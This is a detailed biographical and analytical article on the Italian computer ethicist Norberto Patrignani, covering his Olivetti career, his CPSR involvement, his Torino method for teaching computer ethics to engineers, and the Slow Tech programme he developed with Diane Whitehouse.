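# Norberto Patrignani: career, teaching of computer ethics and views on AI

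## Education, industry career and professional societies

Norberto Patrignani is an Italian computer scientist who teaches computer ethics to engineers. From 1974 to 1999 he worked in the research division of Olivetti, the typewriter and computer maker based in Ivrea. He has taught doctoral students at Politecnico di Torino since 2008, and received his own doctorate in computer ethics from Uppsala University in Sweden in 2020.

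He therefore came to ethics through engineering, which matters for his teaching because his courses are for engineers. In his doctoral thesis, *Teaching Computer Ethics*, he asks how universities can prepare the next generation of computer professionals to be "ethically grounded". By computer professionals he means the engineers and developers who design or build information and communication technologies (ICT), and he had been one himself for twenty-five years. In *Počasna tehnologija (Slow Tech)* (2010), an article in Slovene, Patrignani argues that designers put values into a system through its interfaces, architectures, algorithms and protocols, and that they have to recognise how much social responsibility their profession now carries. If he is right, a course for engineers has to cover such design decisions, and it helps if the teacher has made some of them, although an industrial career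 doesn't make the ethical arguments any sounder.

Computer ethics is the study of the moral questions that arise when people design, build and use computer systems. *Computer Ethics in (Higher) Education* (Brey, 2007) also includes the management of information technology and the policies by which a society regulates it. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of a wrong entry in a credit database. Computer ethics covers what the programmers owed that person (perhaps a way to correct the record), what the bank owed, and what the law should require of both. *The teaching of computer ethics on computer science and related degree programmes* (2021), a survey of universities in Europe, includes privacy, surveillance and artificial intelligence among the field's concerns. The subject entered computer science curricula in the United States in 1991, according to the notice for a seminar Patrignani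 gave at Università di Genova (2024). His starting point, according to the same notice, is that technology is not neutral and that technology and society shape each other.

### From Fermo to Ivrea

IRMA's *Norberto Patrignani*, an undated biography on the site of the Information Resources Management Association, lists his qualification in electronics, magna cum laude, from the Montani technical institute in Fermo, in the Marche, and his computer science degree, summa cum laude, from the University of Torino. A short CV, Università di Genova's *Norberto Patrignani*, confirms the Torino degree and adds the Uppsala doctorate. Neither gives a year for the Torino degree, so it is unclear whether he already had it when he joined Olivetti in 1974 or earned it while working there.

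According to both biographies, Patrignani worked at Olivetti from 1974 to 1999, but neither describes his work there. In a message to the mailing list of the Nexa Center, the Politecnico's research centre on the internet and society, Norberto (2021) recalls programming the first microprocessors in assembler, a low-level language specific to each family of chips. He signs with a first name only, but the employer and dates match those in the biographies.

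The rest of the message is about Olivetti's choice of chip. List members were discussing why Bill Gates had come to Ivrea. Norberto remembered a rumour about a young man in a sweatshirt and jeans who was going round the offices trying to sell MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system, for Olivetti's personal computer. By his account, Olivetti went instead with its M20 in 1982, which had a Zilog processor and its own operating system and was incompatible with the IBM PC. A year later the company switched to Intel processors and MS-DOS. He thought the interesting question was why Olivetti had picked Zilog first, but warned that it was hard to discuss such choices by email forty years later, outside their historical context. He does not say that he worked on the M20.

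Olivetti did a good deal of advanced software work while Patrignani was there. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Technological Excellence* describes programmers developing interactively on Berkeley's version of Unix, compilers for languages from Pascal to Smalltalk, and an Olivetti Advanced Technology Center in Silicon Valley that already had a group of artificial intelligence researchers in the early 1980s. Patrignani's biographies do not connect him with any of these projects. The most specific work recorded from his quarter of a century there is assembler programming on early microprocessors.

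### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Fossa, Schiaffonati and Tamburrini write in *Automi e persone*, an Italian introduction to the ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics, that from the early 1980s several Italian researchers joined Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) and took part in its activities. They name Patrignani, of Olivetti in Ivrea, and two computer scientists at the Pisa branch of Italy's national research council, Diego Latella and Luca Simoncini. They don't say what each of the three did in CPSR.

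CPSR grew out of fear of a nuclear war run by computers. In *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, Finn and DuPont (2020) trace it to a mailing list that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory set up in 1981. One of the founders, Severo Ornstein, had begun his career on SAGE, a computerised air-defence system for the American military. The group chose its name in the summer of 1982 and registered as a non-profit in early 1983. Its first president, Brian Cantwell Smith, circulated a statement deploring the use of members' skills for weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril".

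CPSR's main target soon became the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1983 plan for automatic defences against Soviet missiles. CPSR also opposed, with some unease, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which paid for artificial intelligence research out of the military budget. The objection was mostly technical. A missile shield has to react almost at once, which leaves people very little time to intervene. Its software would also be enormous, and programs that large contain errors. Engineers normally find such errors by running a program under realistic conditions, but nobody can stage a full nuclear attack as a test. CPSR's members concluded that the systems would probably be faulty and that nobody should build them.

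A supporter of nuclear deterrence could accept every step of that argument, which made it a strong one for a professional body to put forward. But if the only objection to a weapon is that its software won't work, the objection disappears once the software improves. The members saw this problem. Finn and DuPont describe internal discussions, often led by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, about whether to oppose military computing on moral grounds or only on technical ones.

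CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose doctors had used their professional standing to oppose nuclear war since the 1960s. Local chapters followed their own interests, and the guidelines limited CPSR to education and ruled out lobbying for particular laws. As the Cold War eased, it turned to privacy, surveillance and civil liberties, with funding from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. From 1987 to 2008, as Fossa and colleagues note, CPSR gave its annual Norbert Wiener Award to computer researchers who had promoted the responsible use of their technology.

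Membership could be awkward for people in the industry. Finn and DuPont report that Xerox's managers neither supported their employees' activism nor threatened them over it, but that some members lost opportunities because of the influence of military funding on computer science. Their history deals mostly with the United States, and how Olivetti regarded Patrignani's membership is unknown. He was active in a movement for responsible computing more than twenty years before he began the Torino course, so his interest in the subject began before he left industry.

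### After Olivetti

In 1999 he moved to META Group, a firm in Stamford, Connecticut, that sold companies research and advice on information technology. According to IRMA, he was a senior research analyst there until 2004. His work shifted from developing technology to assessing it for buyers.

By 2009 Patrignani had gone on to teach at the University of Trento and the State University of Milan, and he headed the section on the ethics of information technology at Politeia, a study centre in Milan. The byline of his 2010 article lists both Politecnico di Torino and the Catholic University of Milan. IRMA lists him as senior associate lecturer in computer ethics at the Politecnico's graduate school and lecturer in "ICT & Information Society" at the Catholic University.

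Every later notice lists the Torino post. It is the only post given on the title slide of *La tecnologia non e' un destino*, a talk in Milan (Patrignani, 2019), and in Università di Genova's seminar notice of October 2024. He has therefore probably stopped teaching at the Catholic University, but no end date is on record, and the latest evidence of his work there is from 2010.

### Professional societies and advisory work

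Patrignani's *IA e tecnologie conviviali* (2025), the slides for a lecture in Genoa on 15 December 2025, describes him in the present tense as a teacher of computer ethics at Politecnico di Torino, Italy's representative on IFIP TC9 and a member of the ACM Committee on Professional Ethics. These are the roles that can safely be called current, though the evidence is about a year old.

TC9 is the technical committee on ICT and society of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a federation of national computing societies. The committee's members are mostly national representatives, who bring their own country's work to it and help plan its joint activities. The most visible of these is the Human Choice and Computers conference series. *Slow Tech* (Patrignani and Whitehouse, 2014) is a paper from the eleventh conference, which TC9 held in Turku, Finland, in the summer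 of 2014. Patrignani's co-author, Diane Whitehouse, also co-edited the proceedings. The date he became Italy's representative is not on record.

In Italy, Patrignani has worked with AICA, the Italian computing association, a non-profit founded in 1961. The best-documented example is a study day on computer ethics that AICA and the Nexa Center held at the Politecnico on 18 November 2013. The programme, Centro Nexa's *Computer Ethics* (2013), lists him as chair of the morning session and as a member of the afternoon panel, with the philosopher Luciano Floridi and others. The day's questions included how to prepare new computer scientists for ethical dilemmas and what professional associations could do about them.

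According to De Lotto's *Editorial* in the April 2014 issue of *Mondo Digitale*, AICA's journal, the association's working group on computer ethics organised the study day and ran annual prizes for theses on the subject with the Italian districts of Rotary International. The issue also included a draft code of ethics for people who work in digital technology. De Lotto names Patrignani as a panellist, not as a member of the group, so he should not be credited with the prizes or the code. He kept a link with AICA, whose website hosts the slides of his 2019 Milan talk.

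In the issue that De Lotto introduced, Declan Brady of CEPIS, the council of European computing societies, described the difficulties of using such codes. He belonged to the British and Irish computer societies, each with its own code. His employer, a Japanese multinational, had another, and when it sent him to work at a client's offices, he was expected to follow the client's code too. He asked which of the four applies when they disagree, whether any single code could hold across countries and cultures, and what should happen to a professional who breaks one. He thought the profession should have a code because it lets the public predict how members will behave.

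Patrignani sits on the Committee on Professional Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists. The committee promotes the ACM's code of ethics and helps members interpret it. His membership gives him a part in maintaining a code as well as teaching from one, although his individual contribution is not documented. The undated CV at Università di Genova also lists him as a member of SIGCAS, the ACM's special interest group on computers and society. This is a looser tie, since anyone who pays the dues can join. The 2025 lecture notice does not mention SIGCAS.

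Patrignani's work for European institutions is harder to date. IRMA's biography describes him as an expert for the European Commission's directorate for science and society and for the European Research Council, which funds research across the European Union. Both bodies bring in outside experts to assess research proposals, and they regularly review ethical questions such as how a project will protect volunteers' data. IRMA doesn't specify which kind of assessment Patrignani did. The biography must have been written after the research council began work in 2007, and he was already collaborating with the Commission in 2009. It is unclear whether he still does.

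The same biography mentions his collaboration with I3P, the Politecnico's incubator for innovative companies, but does not date it or describe his role.

### Adriano Olivetti's question

The last slide before the thanks in Patrignani's Genoa lecture quotes Adriano Olivetti (1901–1960), who led Patrignani's old employer, the company that Olivetti's father Camillo had founded. On 23 April 1955, opening a new factory at Pozzuoli, near Naples, Olivetti asked the workers whether industry could set itself goals, and whether those goals lay simply in "the index of profits". In the same speech he answered that the Ivrea factory accepted the rules of the economy it worked in, but had directed its main efforts to the material, cultural and social advancement of the place around it.

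Patrignani's slide includes the two questions and their source, but not the reply or any comment. He joined the company fourteen years after Adriano Olivetti's death, and he does not say on the slide that the speech or Olivetti himself influenced his work.

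## Teaching computer ethics to engineers in Torino

Patrignani teaches his course in the doctoral school of Politecnico di Torino, to engineers who have often spent years studying only technical subjects. In *Embedding Ethics in European Information and Communication Technology Curricula*, a paper from about 2009, Duquenoy, Martens and Patrignani describe how hard it can be to interest such students in ethics. They quote a witness's reply to a House of Lords committee, which had asked in 2008 how IT professionals learn about privacy. The witness said that privacy was in the courses and the exams, but most students skipped it because it carried few marks and was "worthy but boring".

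The Torino course has run since 2008. In May 2015, when members of the Nexa Center's mailing list were discussing *Così l'umano può difendersi dal postumano*, an article by the jurist Stefano Rodotà, Patrignani added what he called good news on the subject: 171 people had enrolled in his course that year. Two years later he told the list that the number of participants was always high (Norberto, 2017). An enrollment of 171 is large for a doctoral course, but both statements come from Patrignani himself, and in neither does he say whether the students chose the course freely.

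Teaching computer ethics was also unusual in Italy. A 2014 editorial in AICA's journal, *Mondo Digitale*, complained that Italian universities paid the subject little attention and named Trento and the Politecnico di Torino as important exceptions. Patrignani had taught at both. The editorial blamed the way Italian universities are organised by discipline, which leaves little room for subjects that fall between disciplines.

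He was still teaching the course in September 2020, according to his message announcing his doctoral thesis to the list (Norberto, 2020). The notice for his December 2025 lecture in Genoa still lists the post, but there is no record of whether the course is running this academic year.

### Four steps, worked through on a DNA database

*Computer Ethics Helicopter View*, a set of slides by Patrignani from 2010 or later, describes the method he used at the doctoral school in 2008. Students describe a real and controversial case and draw its stakeholders' network, a diagram of the parties the system affects and the relations between them. They use the diagram to identify ethical issues, then design alternative scenarios.

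Duquenoy and colleagues call this a bottom-up approach. Students start from a system they understand as engineers and, with the teacher's help, "climb" towards its social and ethical consequences. Duquenoy and colleagues give a national DNA database as their example of a starting point but don't work it through, so the details below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a government keeps the DNA profiles of three million people whom the police have arrested. A profile is a short list of numbers describing selected stretches of a person's DNA. The police take a sample at each arrest, a laboratory turns it into a profile, and software compares every profile from a crime scene with the whole collection. Controversially, the government also keeps the profiles of people who are later acquitted. In his slides, Patrignani tells students to look at a case on several levels, from individuals through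 communities and institutions up to nations and the world. At the individual level, an acquitted woman worries about her own record. At the community level, students might notice that the police make far more arrests in some districts than in others, so the database includes a larger share of the people who live there.

**The stakeholders' network.** Patrignani's students begin with three nodes: policy makers, developers and users. Here those would be the interior ministry, the software company and the police. Students then add the people whose profiles are in the database, their relatives, the laboratory, the courts, defence lawyers, victims of crime and the data protection authority. Some of the links might look like this:

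| Link | What passes along it | Is it balanced? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police and arrested person | A sample, in one direction | No. The person cannot refuse and may not know how to get the profile deleted. |
| Arrested person and relatives | Shared DNA | No. A near match can lead the police to a brother who has never given a sample. |
| Laboratory and court | A report of a match | Only partly. The judge depends on statistics that few judges can check. |
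| Ministry and software company | Money and specifications one way, software the other | Roughly, until the ministry can no longer change supplier. |
| Victim and police | Evidence one way, the hope of an arrest the other | No. The victim cannot search the database or order a search. |

The question in the last column is central to the exercise. Patrignani and Iordanis Kavathatzopoulos of Uppsala University explain it in *The need for multiple approaches for ethics in technology education*, a paper in *Proceedings of the ETHICOMP 2022*, edited by Koskinen, Kimppa and colleagues. Students ask whether each link is symmetrical or rests on power, and what values it contains. They compare the parties at each end by power, size, role, values and desires. For this comparison, the paper refers to the pair's 2021 conference paper, *Teaching of Technology IS Teaching of Ethics. But How?* As its title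 suggests, that paper claims that an engineer who learns to build a system is already learning ethics, well or badly.

Most of the unbalanced links lead to an ethical issue. The link between the police and the arrested person raises questions of consent and deletion, and the link to relatives raises the privacy of people who are not in the database at all. The laboratory's link with the court raises a more technical problem. Suppose a damaged sample yields only a partial profile, which one unrelated person in a million would match by chance. A search of three million profiles will then produce about three chance matches, and the culprit may not be in the database. A developer has to decide how to show these results to a detective. A detective who sees the word "match" in red letters would conduct a quite different interview from one who sees a sentence about the expected number of false matches.

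**Alternative scenarios.** Patrignani's slides call this the most challenging step. Students ask what is right and wrong in the case, whether they can propose something different, and what the computer professionals involved should do. The options on the slide include a moratorium and the precautionary principle, under which those proposing a risky activity must show that it is safe, even before scientists have established what harm it does.

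He also gives students four "drivers" of change, adapted from the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig: architecture, law, education and the market. For the DNA database, changing the architecture might mean using software that automatically deletes a profile after an acquittal. Parliament could restrict the database to convicted people. The police could train detectives to understand chance matches, and the ministry could refuse to buy any system that doesn't log searches.

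Each of these has a disadvantage for somebody in the network. If the software deletes the profiles of acquitted people, some later crimes will go unsolved, and their victims are stakeholders too. The four steps reveal such conflicts well but include no rule for settling them. Students still have to argue about how much an unsolved burglary or murder weighs against the privacy of an acquitted person.

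### Two pneumatophores

In their 2022 paper, Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos present the stakeholders' network and two other approaches, one based on the lives of computing experts and the other on psychology. They accept that there is no "silver bullet" for teaching ethics to engineers, and say the teacher should choose an approach based on the students' age and culture, the type of university and the time available.

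The biographical approach uses people called "pneumatophores", literally "spirit bearers", who are computing experts whose lives can serve students as a moral example. The teacher goes through the history of computing, partly to show that many present dilemmas are old, and introduces these people along the way. Students study each life together with the technology, economy and politics of its time.

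One of them is René Carmille (1886–1945), who worked in the French demographic service during the Nazi occupation. The service used punched-card machines, and column 11 of the cards held a person's religion. By Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos's account, Carmille modified the machines so that they did not print column 11, which saved many Jews from the concentration camps. He was arrested in 1944 and did not talk, even under torture. He died in Dachau on 25 January 1945. Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos suggest that he was the first "ethical hacker". They rely on a history of hacking in an IEEE publication for this and do not estimate how many people he saved, so a teacher who wants to use the story as history would need to look further. It is a very clear lesson in design, because a student who has just drawn the network for a DNA database can see why a small technical change to a single field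 of data mattered.

Severo Ornstein's life is closer to an ordinary career, and he did not have to sabotage anything or risk his life. He joined MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1955, and in 1969 he was at Bolt Beranek & Newman, where he did pioneering work on what became the internet. He later recalled his worry that many colleagues "had their heads down" and were ignoring the social consequences of their work. In 1982 he helped found CPSR, organising other people who shared that worry.

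The list also includes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who refused to publish work that the military might misuse, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who warned against handing human judgement to computers. Donald Gotterbarn, who wrote codes of ethics and a procedure for assessing the impact of software projects, is probably the most useful model for students who will spend their careers working on projects. Aaron Swartz downloaded 4.8 million articles from an academic database and faced prison for it. Edward Snowden revealed the mass surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency. People disagree strongly about Snowden, which may make him a better subject for a seminar than a hero everyone admires.

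### The Earth as a stakeholder

The 2022 paper adds the planet as a node in every network. It argues that human activity now alters the atmosphere, so the Earth's future depends on human decisions and engineers have to count the planet among the parties they affect. An engineer who draws this node has to ask about the minerals and rare earths used to build digital systems, the electricity used by data centres, and the electronic waste the systems become.

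How much the Earth's node adds depends on the case. For a DNA database, it would lead to some servers and laboratory freezers, which few people would consider the main problem. It might be the most important node in the diagram for a plan to replace every phone in a company each year. Unlike the other stakeholders, the planet can't be asked what it wants, so in a classroom discussion a student has to speak for it and will bring their own view of what it needs.

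### Kavathatzopoulos and ethical competence

The psychological approach comes from Iordanis Kavathatzopoulos's field. His Uppsala University staff page lists him as professor of human-computer interaction and docent (a senior Swedish academic qualification) in psychology. He has published on moral judgement since the 1980s. His page at INSEIT, an international society for information ethics, lists ethical competence and its training and assessment among his main interests.

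Kavathatzopoulos treats ethical competence as a skill in thinking, separate from the values a person holds. His undated paper on computer support for moral decisions builds on two terms from the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, autonomy and heteronomy. People think autonomously about a moral problem when they analyse it critically, consider the relevant values and possible actions, and work out how each action would affect each interest. In heteronomy, they confuse their goals and feelings with the method for solving the problem and don't see its context clearly. Kavathatzopoulos argues that autonomous thinking is harder about moral problems than about technical ones. For example, an engineer may well guess whether a surveillance system is acceptable, though they would never guess the load on a bridge.

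Teaching people the right principles may therefore not make them competent, since they can apply a principle as unthinkingly as they follow an order. Kavathatzopoulos says this of what he calls the classical approach, which supplies moral philosophy, lists of principles and stakeholder interests, or ready-made solutions. He grants that the approach has strengths but says it does not train the skill.

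Kavathatzopoulos's theory raises problems for parts of the Torino method. If the teacher draws the stakeholders' network on the board, it is a list of stakeholder interests, which on this theory would do little good. The students have to find the missing nodes themselves. Pneumatophores carry a similar risk, because a student who does what Carmille would have done is following an authority, though an admirable one. Kavathatzopoulos even cited software that Gotterbarn helped write as an example of the classical approach, years before the joint paper included Gotterbarn among the pneumatophores. Teaching with pneumatophores is compatible with Kavathatzopoulos's theory if students ask how these people reasoned and where they might have gone wrong.

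The 2022 paper uses the physicist Richard Feynman in a similar way. Feynman worked on the atomic bomb from 1942 to 1946. When asked about it later, he answered, "I simply didn't think, ok?" In 1986 he took part in the investigation of the Space Shuttle disaster, and his rigour helped establish the truth. Since his intelligence was never in doubt, Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos attribute the difference between the two cases to awareness of context. Scientists and engineers can concentrate so hard on a problem that they stop asking what the solution is for.

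They propose an exercise to counter this. The class splits into developers, users and policy makers and takes up a real case with a complex network. Each group brainstorms and identifies the ethical issues from its own position. Then the users become developers, the developers become policy makers and the policy makers become users. In the DNA case, a student who had just defended the software company's cheap design would have to defend the deletion rules in parliament, and then answer arguments he or she had made ten minutes earlier. Patrignani's slides on the 2008 course already include the three teams, but not the role swap, which the 2022 paper calls the key step.

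In an earlier paper, *On the Difficult Task of Teaching Computer Ethics to Engineers*, Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos (2017) address why engineers should do this work. They identify computer professionals as the starting point of the stakeholders' network for ICT as a whole, and conclude that ethics courses for engineers are important. One could start the network elsewhere, since a ministry decides to have a DNA database before any engineer designs one, and an engineer who objects may lose the contract to another. But the ministry is unlikely to specify what the screen shows for a partial match, and an ethics course can prepare engineers for decisions of that size.

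### The Uppsala thesis

Patrignani brought this work together in his 2020 doctoral thesis, *Teaching Computer Ethics*, on how universities can give engineers ethical competence. He focuses on computer professionals because he regards their skills and professional codes as the source of fundamental design choices, though he recognises that these professionals usually work inside companies and other organisations.

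The thesis proposes two tools, an analysis of the stakeholders' network and a set of three questions about whether a system is good, clean and fair. The questions come from Slow Tech, the programme for ICT by Patrignani and Diane Whitehouse. The tools fit together reasonably well, since the questions give students a standard for judging what they find in the network, which the network analysis lacks.

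The thesis relies on his method and his own experience of teaching at the Politecnico as evidence, which he says provide "interesting results in this direction". The abstract gives no figures and does not name a supervisor. Kavathatzopoulos, an Uppsala professor who was already publishing with Patrignani in 2017, is an obvious candidate, but co-authorship doesn't establish that he supervised the thesis.

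### Does the teaching work?

The 2022 paper reports that its authors use the approach with doctoral students at both their universities, "with positive results". Real stories about engineers engage the students. The networks start with three nodes and grow to between twelve and twenty on average, which allows a richer analysis of relations. Students also learn to reflect on their own ethical skills and on phronesis, Aristotle's word for the practical wisdom to act well in a complex situation.

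The growth of the networks is the only numerical result, and it is hard to interpret. Students who are told to look for more stakeholders will find more, and would probably do so after twenty minutes of working alone. The paper has no comparison group to rule this out. It also doesn't report whether students draw larger networks for a new case without prompting, which would be better evidence of a lasting skill. Even a network of twenty nodes can omit the most important stakeholder. The paper has no data on the students' later jobs, so it doesn't show whether any of them went on to design a system differently. Duquenoy and colleagues reported earlier that students' reaction was "usually quite positive", but this is about whether they liked the course.

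Kavathatzopoulos could have helped measure whether the course improved autonomous thinking. His Uppsala University publication list includes a scale for ethical competence in politics (1998), questionnaires for politics and for working life (2000) and a measurement model for business (2006). The Torino students could have filled in a suitable version before and after the course, alongside a comparison group of doctoral students who hadn't taken it. The 2022 paper reports no such scores. By contrast, *Ethical decision-making in academic contexts* (Jedličková, 2025) examines what the Konstanz method, a structured form of dilemma discussion, contributed to students' moral competence when it was introduced into doctoral seminars.

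Outside research gives some support to the kind of teaching Patrignani does. *The teaching of computer ethics on computer science and related degree programmes*, for which Stavrakakis and colleagues surveyed universities across Europe, cites a 2019 study in which Lester and Dalat-Ward found that combining cases with deliberation and role playing was more efficient than traditional lectures. Their students also gained in confidence, critical thinking and openness to other views. This makes it more plausible that the Torino method works, although the study covered a different course with different students. The survey also cites Hess and Fore (2018), who found that American engineering ethics teaching varied so much in its aims and assessment that they asked educators to define their goals clearly and produce evidence of having met them. Patrignani's courses, like many others, lack such evidence.

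The survey covered what universities taught but did not test what students learned. Stavrakakis and colleagues ran it for six weeks from January 2020, so it describes Europe before the pandemic and the general use of chatbots. Sixty-one universities in 23 countries answered, about 40 per cent of those the researchers approached. Thirty-nine taught computer ethics to computing students and 22 did not. Seven of those 22 were Italian, though Italy also had more respondents than any other country. Universities interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, in which case the real share that taught it was lower.

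By these standards Torino had started early, and its use of role playing was uncommon. Among the universities that taught the subject, 81 per cent used lectures at least occasionally and 69 per cent used case studies, but only 13 per cent used role playing that often, and 78 per cent used it seldom or never. Patrignani's industrial background was less unusual than it might seem, because 72 per cent of these universities had computer ethics teachers who came from computer science. Duquenoy and colleagues thought such a background was an advantage. About a quarter of students at Leuven University College in Belgium chose an optional ethics course, and Duquenoy and colleagues attributed this partly to its lecturer, a specialist in network security and computer forensics.

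The survey also suggests why few universities had copied the method. Of those that taught no computer ethics, 73 per cent cited a lack of time, and the same share cited a lack of available staff. Among those that did teach it, nearly half gave it five hours a semester or less. Lester and Dalat-Ward found that their mixture of cases and role playing required a great deal of preparation before each class. A lecturer with five hours for the whole subject could perhaps fit in only one case, such as the DNA database, with one change of roles.

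## Slow Tech and the work with Diane Whitehouse

Slow Tech is Patrignani and Diane Whitehouse's name for ICT that is good for its users, clean for the environment and fair to the workers who make it. The three questions in Patrignani's thesis come from this idea. Patrignani used the name in 2010, and he and Whitehouse have developed the idea together since 2013.

Whitehouse is a social scientist who specialises in digital health policy. According to *Diane Whitehouse* (2014), a biography on the HealthManagement magazine website, she spent eight years on accessibility and digital health policy at the European Commission and set up The Castlegate Consultancy in Britain in 2007. In 2014 she chaired IFIP TC9 and its working group on social accountability and computing. A later profile, also called *Diane Whitehouse*, lists her as editor-in-chief and principal policy analyst at the European Health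 Telematics Association in Brussels.

There is no record of how Patrignani and Whitehouse met, but it was probably through IFIP. The earliest record of them working together is from a conference that the working group held in Maribor, Slovenia, on 17 and 18 May 2010. The call for papers, IFIP's *Converging Technologies* (2010), lists Whitehouse as a co-chair and Patrignani as a member of the programme committee.

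### From Maribor to the 2018 book

The Maribor conference was about the merging of computing with biotechnology, nanotechnology and brain science. Patrignani gave a talk there that he called a manifesto for Slow Tech. His Slovene article of the same year is probably a version of the talk, since it has almost the same title and its translator, Franci Pivec, was the conference's local organiser.

Patrignani starts the article by noting that making a two-gram memory chip takes 1.7 kilograms of fuel, chemicals and other materials. He asks whether Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, is compatible with sustainable development, and why people should replace their computers every 18 months when the old ones still work reasonably well. He expects readers to call him a Luddite, and answers that he objects to the speed and consequences of automation, not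 to automation itself.

His slogan at this stage, "slower, deeper, softer", came from the Italian journalist and politician Alexander Langer, who had reversed the Olympic motto "faster, higher, stronger". Patrignani's clearest example is a system that connects an elderly person's home to a control centre. An engineer may choose the fastest communication protocol, but it will frustrate someone who moves and speaks slowly, and a slower one will work better. A "softer" system would also let that person switch off the monitoring.

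Patrignani and Whitehouse began using the words "good, clean and fair" in their first joint paper, which they presented at the ETHICOMP conference in Kolding, Denmark, in 2013. In it they discuss a project to cut hospitals' energy use by 20 per cent, Adriano Olivetti's company, and a robot that prepares cancer drugs. They offer Slow Tech as a "new pair of glasses" and warn against treating it as a formal checklist.

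In a 2014 journal article, *Slow Tech: a quest for good, clean and fair ICT*, Patrignani and Whitehouse argued that the limits of the human body and of the planet call for a new paradigm in ICT design, and described three scenarios as case studies. The practical steps they proposed included having universities teach the social and ethical implications of computing and professional associations bring ethics into their members' career development. In *Computers, Time and Speed*, another 2014 paper, Whitehouse and Patrignani used five cases with very long timescales to question the industry's obsession with speed, including Onkalo, Finland's underground store for nuclear waste.

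They also tried to reach companies. In a 2015 article in *Information Technology & People*, Patrignani and Whitehouse proposed Slow Tech as a bridge between computer ethics and business ethics. Many technology companies already publish a policy on social responsibility, and they could use the three criteria to compare that policy with the goods they sell. The article illustrates the difficulties of doing this with three company cases and concludes that Slow Tech in corporate settings needs further study.

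In the roadmap, another article from 2015, Patrignani and Whitehouse asked manufacturers to check their suppliers and design hardware for recycling. They wrote that cloud companies should use standard data formats so that customers can leave, and that countries receiving electronic waste should demand new international rules. They also proposed a checklist, although they had warned against a formal one two years earlier. The checklist, which nobody had drawn up yet, could run from the origin of the raw materials to the place where the discarded device goes, and might eventually lead to certification.

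*Slow Tech and ICT* (Patrignani and Whitehouse, 2018), a 148-page book, develops the approach and offers principles for use in business. In a short 2019 article, Patrignani and Whitehouse described Slow Tech as a "heuristic compass", a rough guide for finding a direction. Such a guide may be enough for teaching engineers, but a company that wants to certify a phone needs a checklist.

### What the three words mean

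Carlo Petrini started the Slow Food movement in Piedmont in the 1980s to oppose fast food and defend local farming and cooking. Patrignani and Whitehouse looked for an equivalent in computing for each of its three criteria.

| Criterion | In Slow Food | In Slow Tech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Food tastes good and is a pleasure to eat. | Designers start from human needs and allow for human limits, such as forgetfulness, distraction and old age. |
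| Clean | Producing and eating the food does not harm the environment, animals or health. | Makers limit environmental harm over the whole life of a device, from mining to disposal. |
| Fair | Small producers get fair pay and conditions, and consumers can afford the food. | Companies respect the rights, health and safety of workers along the entire supply chain. |

Patrignani and Whitehouse borrowed the term "fair" from Slow Food, but their definition of fair ICT doesn't include Slow Food's condition that prices be affordable. This matters because they expect clean devices to cost more. They also moved open standards and open-source software from "fair" in 2013 to "good" in 2019. As a result, a locked phone from a factory with excellent working conditions would fail the 2013 definition of "fair" but meet the 2019 one.

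The Swedish researchers Lars Hallnäs and Johan Redström had already introduced a similarly named idea, "slow technology", in 2001. It was a programme for designing things that encourage reflection and mental rest. *On the Philosophy of Slow Technology* (Hallnäs, 2015) describes its aim as "slowness in use" rather than efficiency at a task. A device that printed one of its owner's old photographs every few weeks would fit this programme well, even if children had mined the metals in it, while a fast, repairable laptop made by well-paid workers would not, though it might fit Slow Tech. The two ideas have since moved closer together. Guy's (2026) review of the 2025 anthology *Slow Technology Reader* connects slow technology with the exploitation of natural resources and human labour.

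### The case for slowing down

Patrignani and Whitehouse don't set out their case as a formal argument, but its steps are roughly these:

1. ICT affects its users, the planet and the workers who make it.
2. Designers can foresee some of these effects.
3. Foresight takes time, and it takes the participation of people outside the design team.
4. Designers should therefore slow down where it is needed.

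The first step is easy to support. *The clean side of Slow Tech* (Patrignani and Whitehouse, 2015) cites the mining of coltan in Congo, often by children, and a dump in Accra, Ghana, that was growing by about 215,000 tons of discarded electronics a year. It is harder to say whether ICT is bad for the climate overall. The article also reports an estimate by the Global e-Sustainability Initiative, an industry group, that in 2020 ICT would cause 1.27 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and save the equivalent of 9.1 billion elsewhere, about seven times as much. Patrignani and Whitehouse reply that the emissions from building devices and handling their waste need further research. This doubt is reasonable, but if the industry's figure is even half right, slowing down the wrong technologies would increase emissions.

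An engineer can work out in advance that a hurried protocol will annoy a slow speaker, or that a phone nobody can open will have a short life. Forecasts about whole industries are much less reliable. In 2019 Patrignani and Whitehouse repeated a press prediction that ICT would use 20 per cent of the world's electricity by 2025. That year has passed, and the data centres behind the prediction use far less than that. The second step holds as long as "some of these effects" means mostly the near and physical ones.

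For the third step they rely on Joseph Weizenbaum, who said in 1991 that computers do not follow the rhythm people need for meaningful decisions. They also recommend participatory design, in which future users join the design team. This works for nurses in a local hospital, but miners in Congo are unlikely to take part, and future generations, whom the roadmap counts as stakeholders, cannot. Some effects appear only after thousands of people use a system, and designers may learn more about these from a small release they can withdraw than from another year of discussion.

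The conclusion depends on what "slow" means, and Patrignani and Whitehouse use the word for several things. Replacing phones less often reduces waste, and slowing the flow of messages protects people's attention. The argument from foresight directly supports only a slower design process. Fairness requires the least slowness, since a factory can raise wages without launching fewer models, although a rushed launch may well mean more overtime. Slow design also harms people when it delays a useful product, as the robot in their 2013 paper shows.

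### A robot for cancer drugs

Patrignani and Whitehouse judge APOTECAchemo, a robotic arm that prepares chemotherapy doses for hospitals, to be good, clean and fair. The Italian company Loccioni developed it in 2010. Nurses and pharmacists who prepare chemotherapy by hand can make dangerous mistakes, and the drugs can harm them. The robot weighs the ingredients, and a barcode system tracks each phase of the work.

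As evidence for "good", they say that the robot protects patients and staff, and that nurses and clinicians from local hospitals helped design it through a dedicated forum. Most of this comes from Loccioni's own website, and the paper gives no error rates from before and after a hospital installed the robot, but the evidence is at least relevant because it is about the robot itself.

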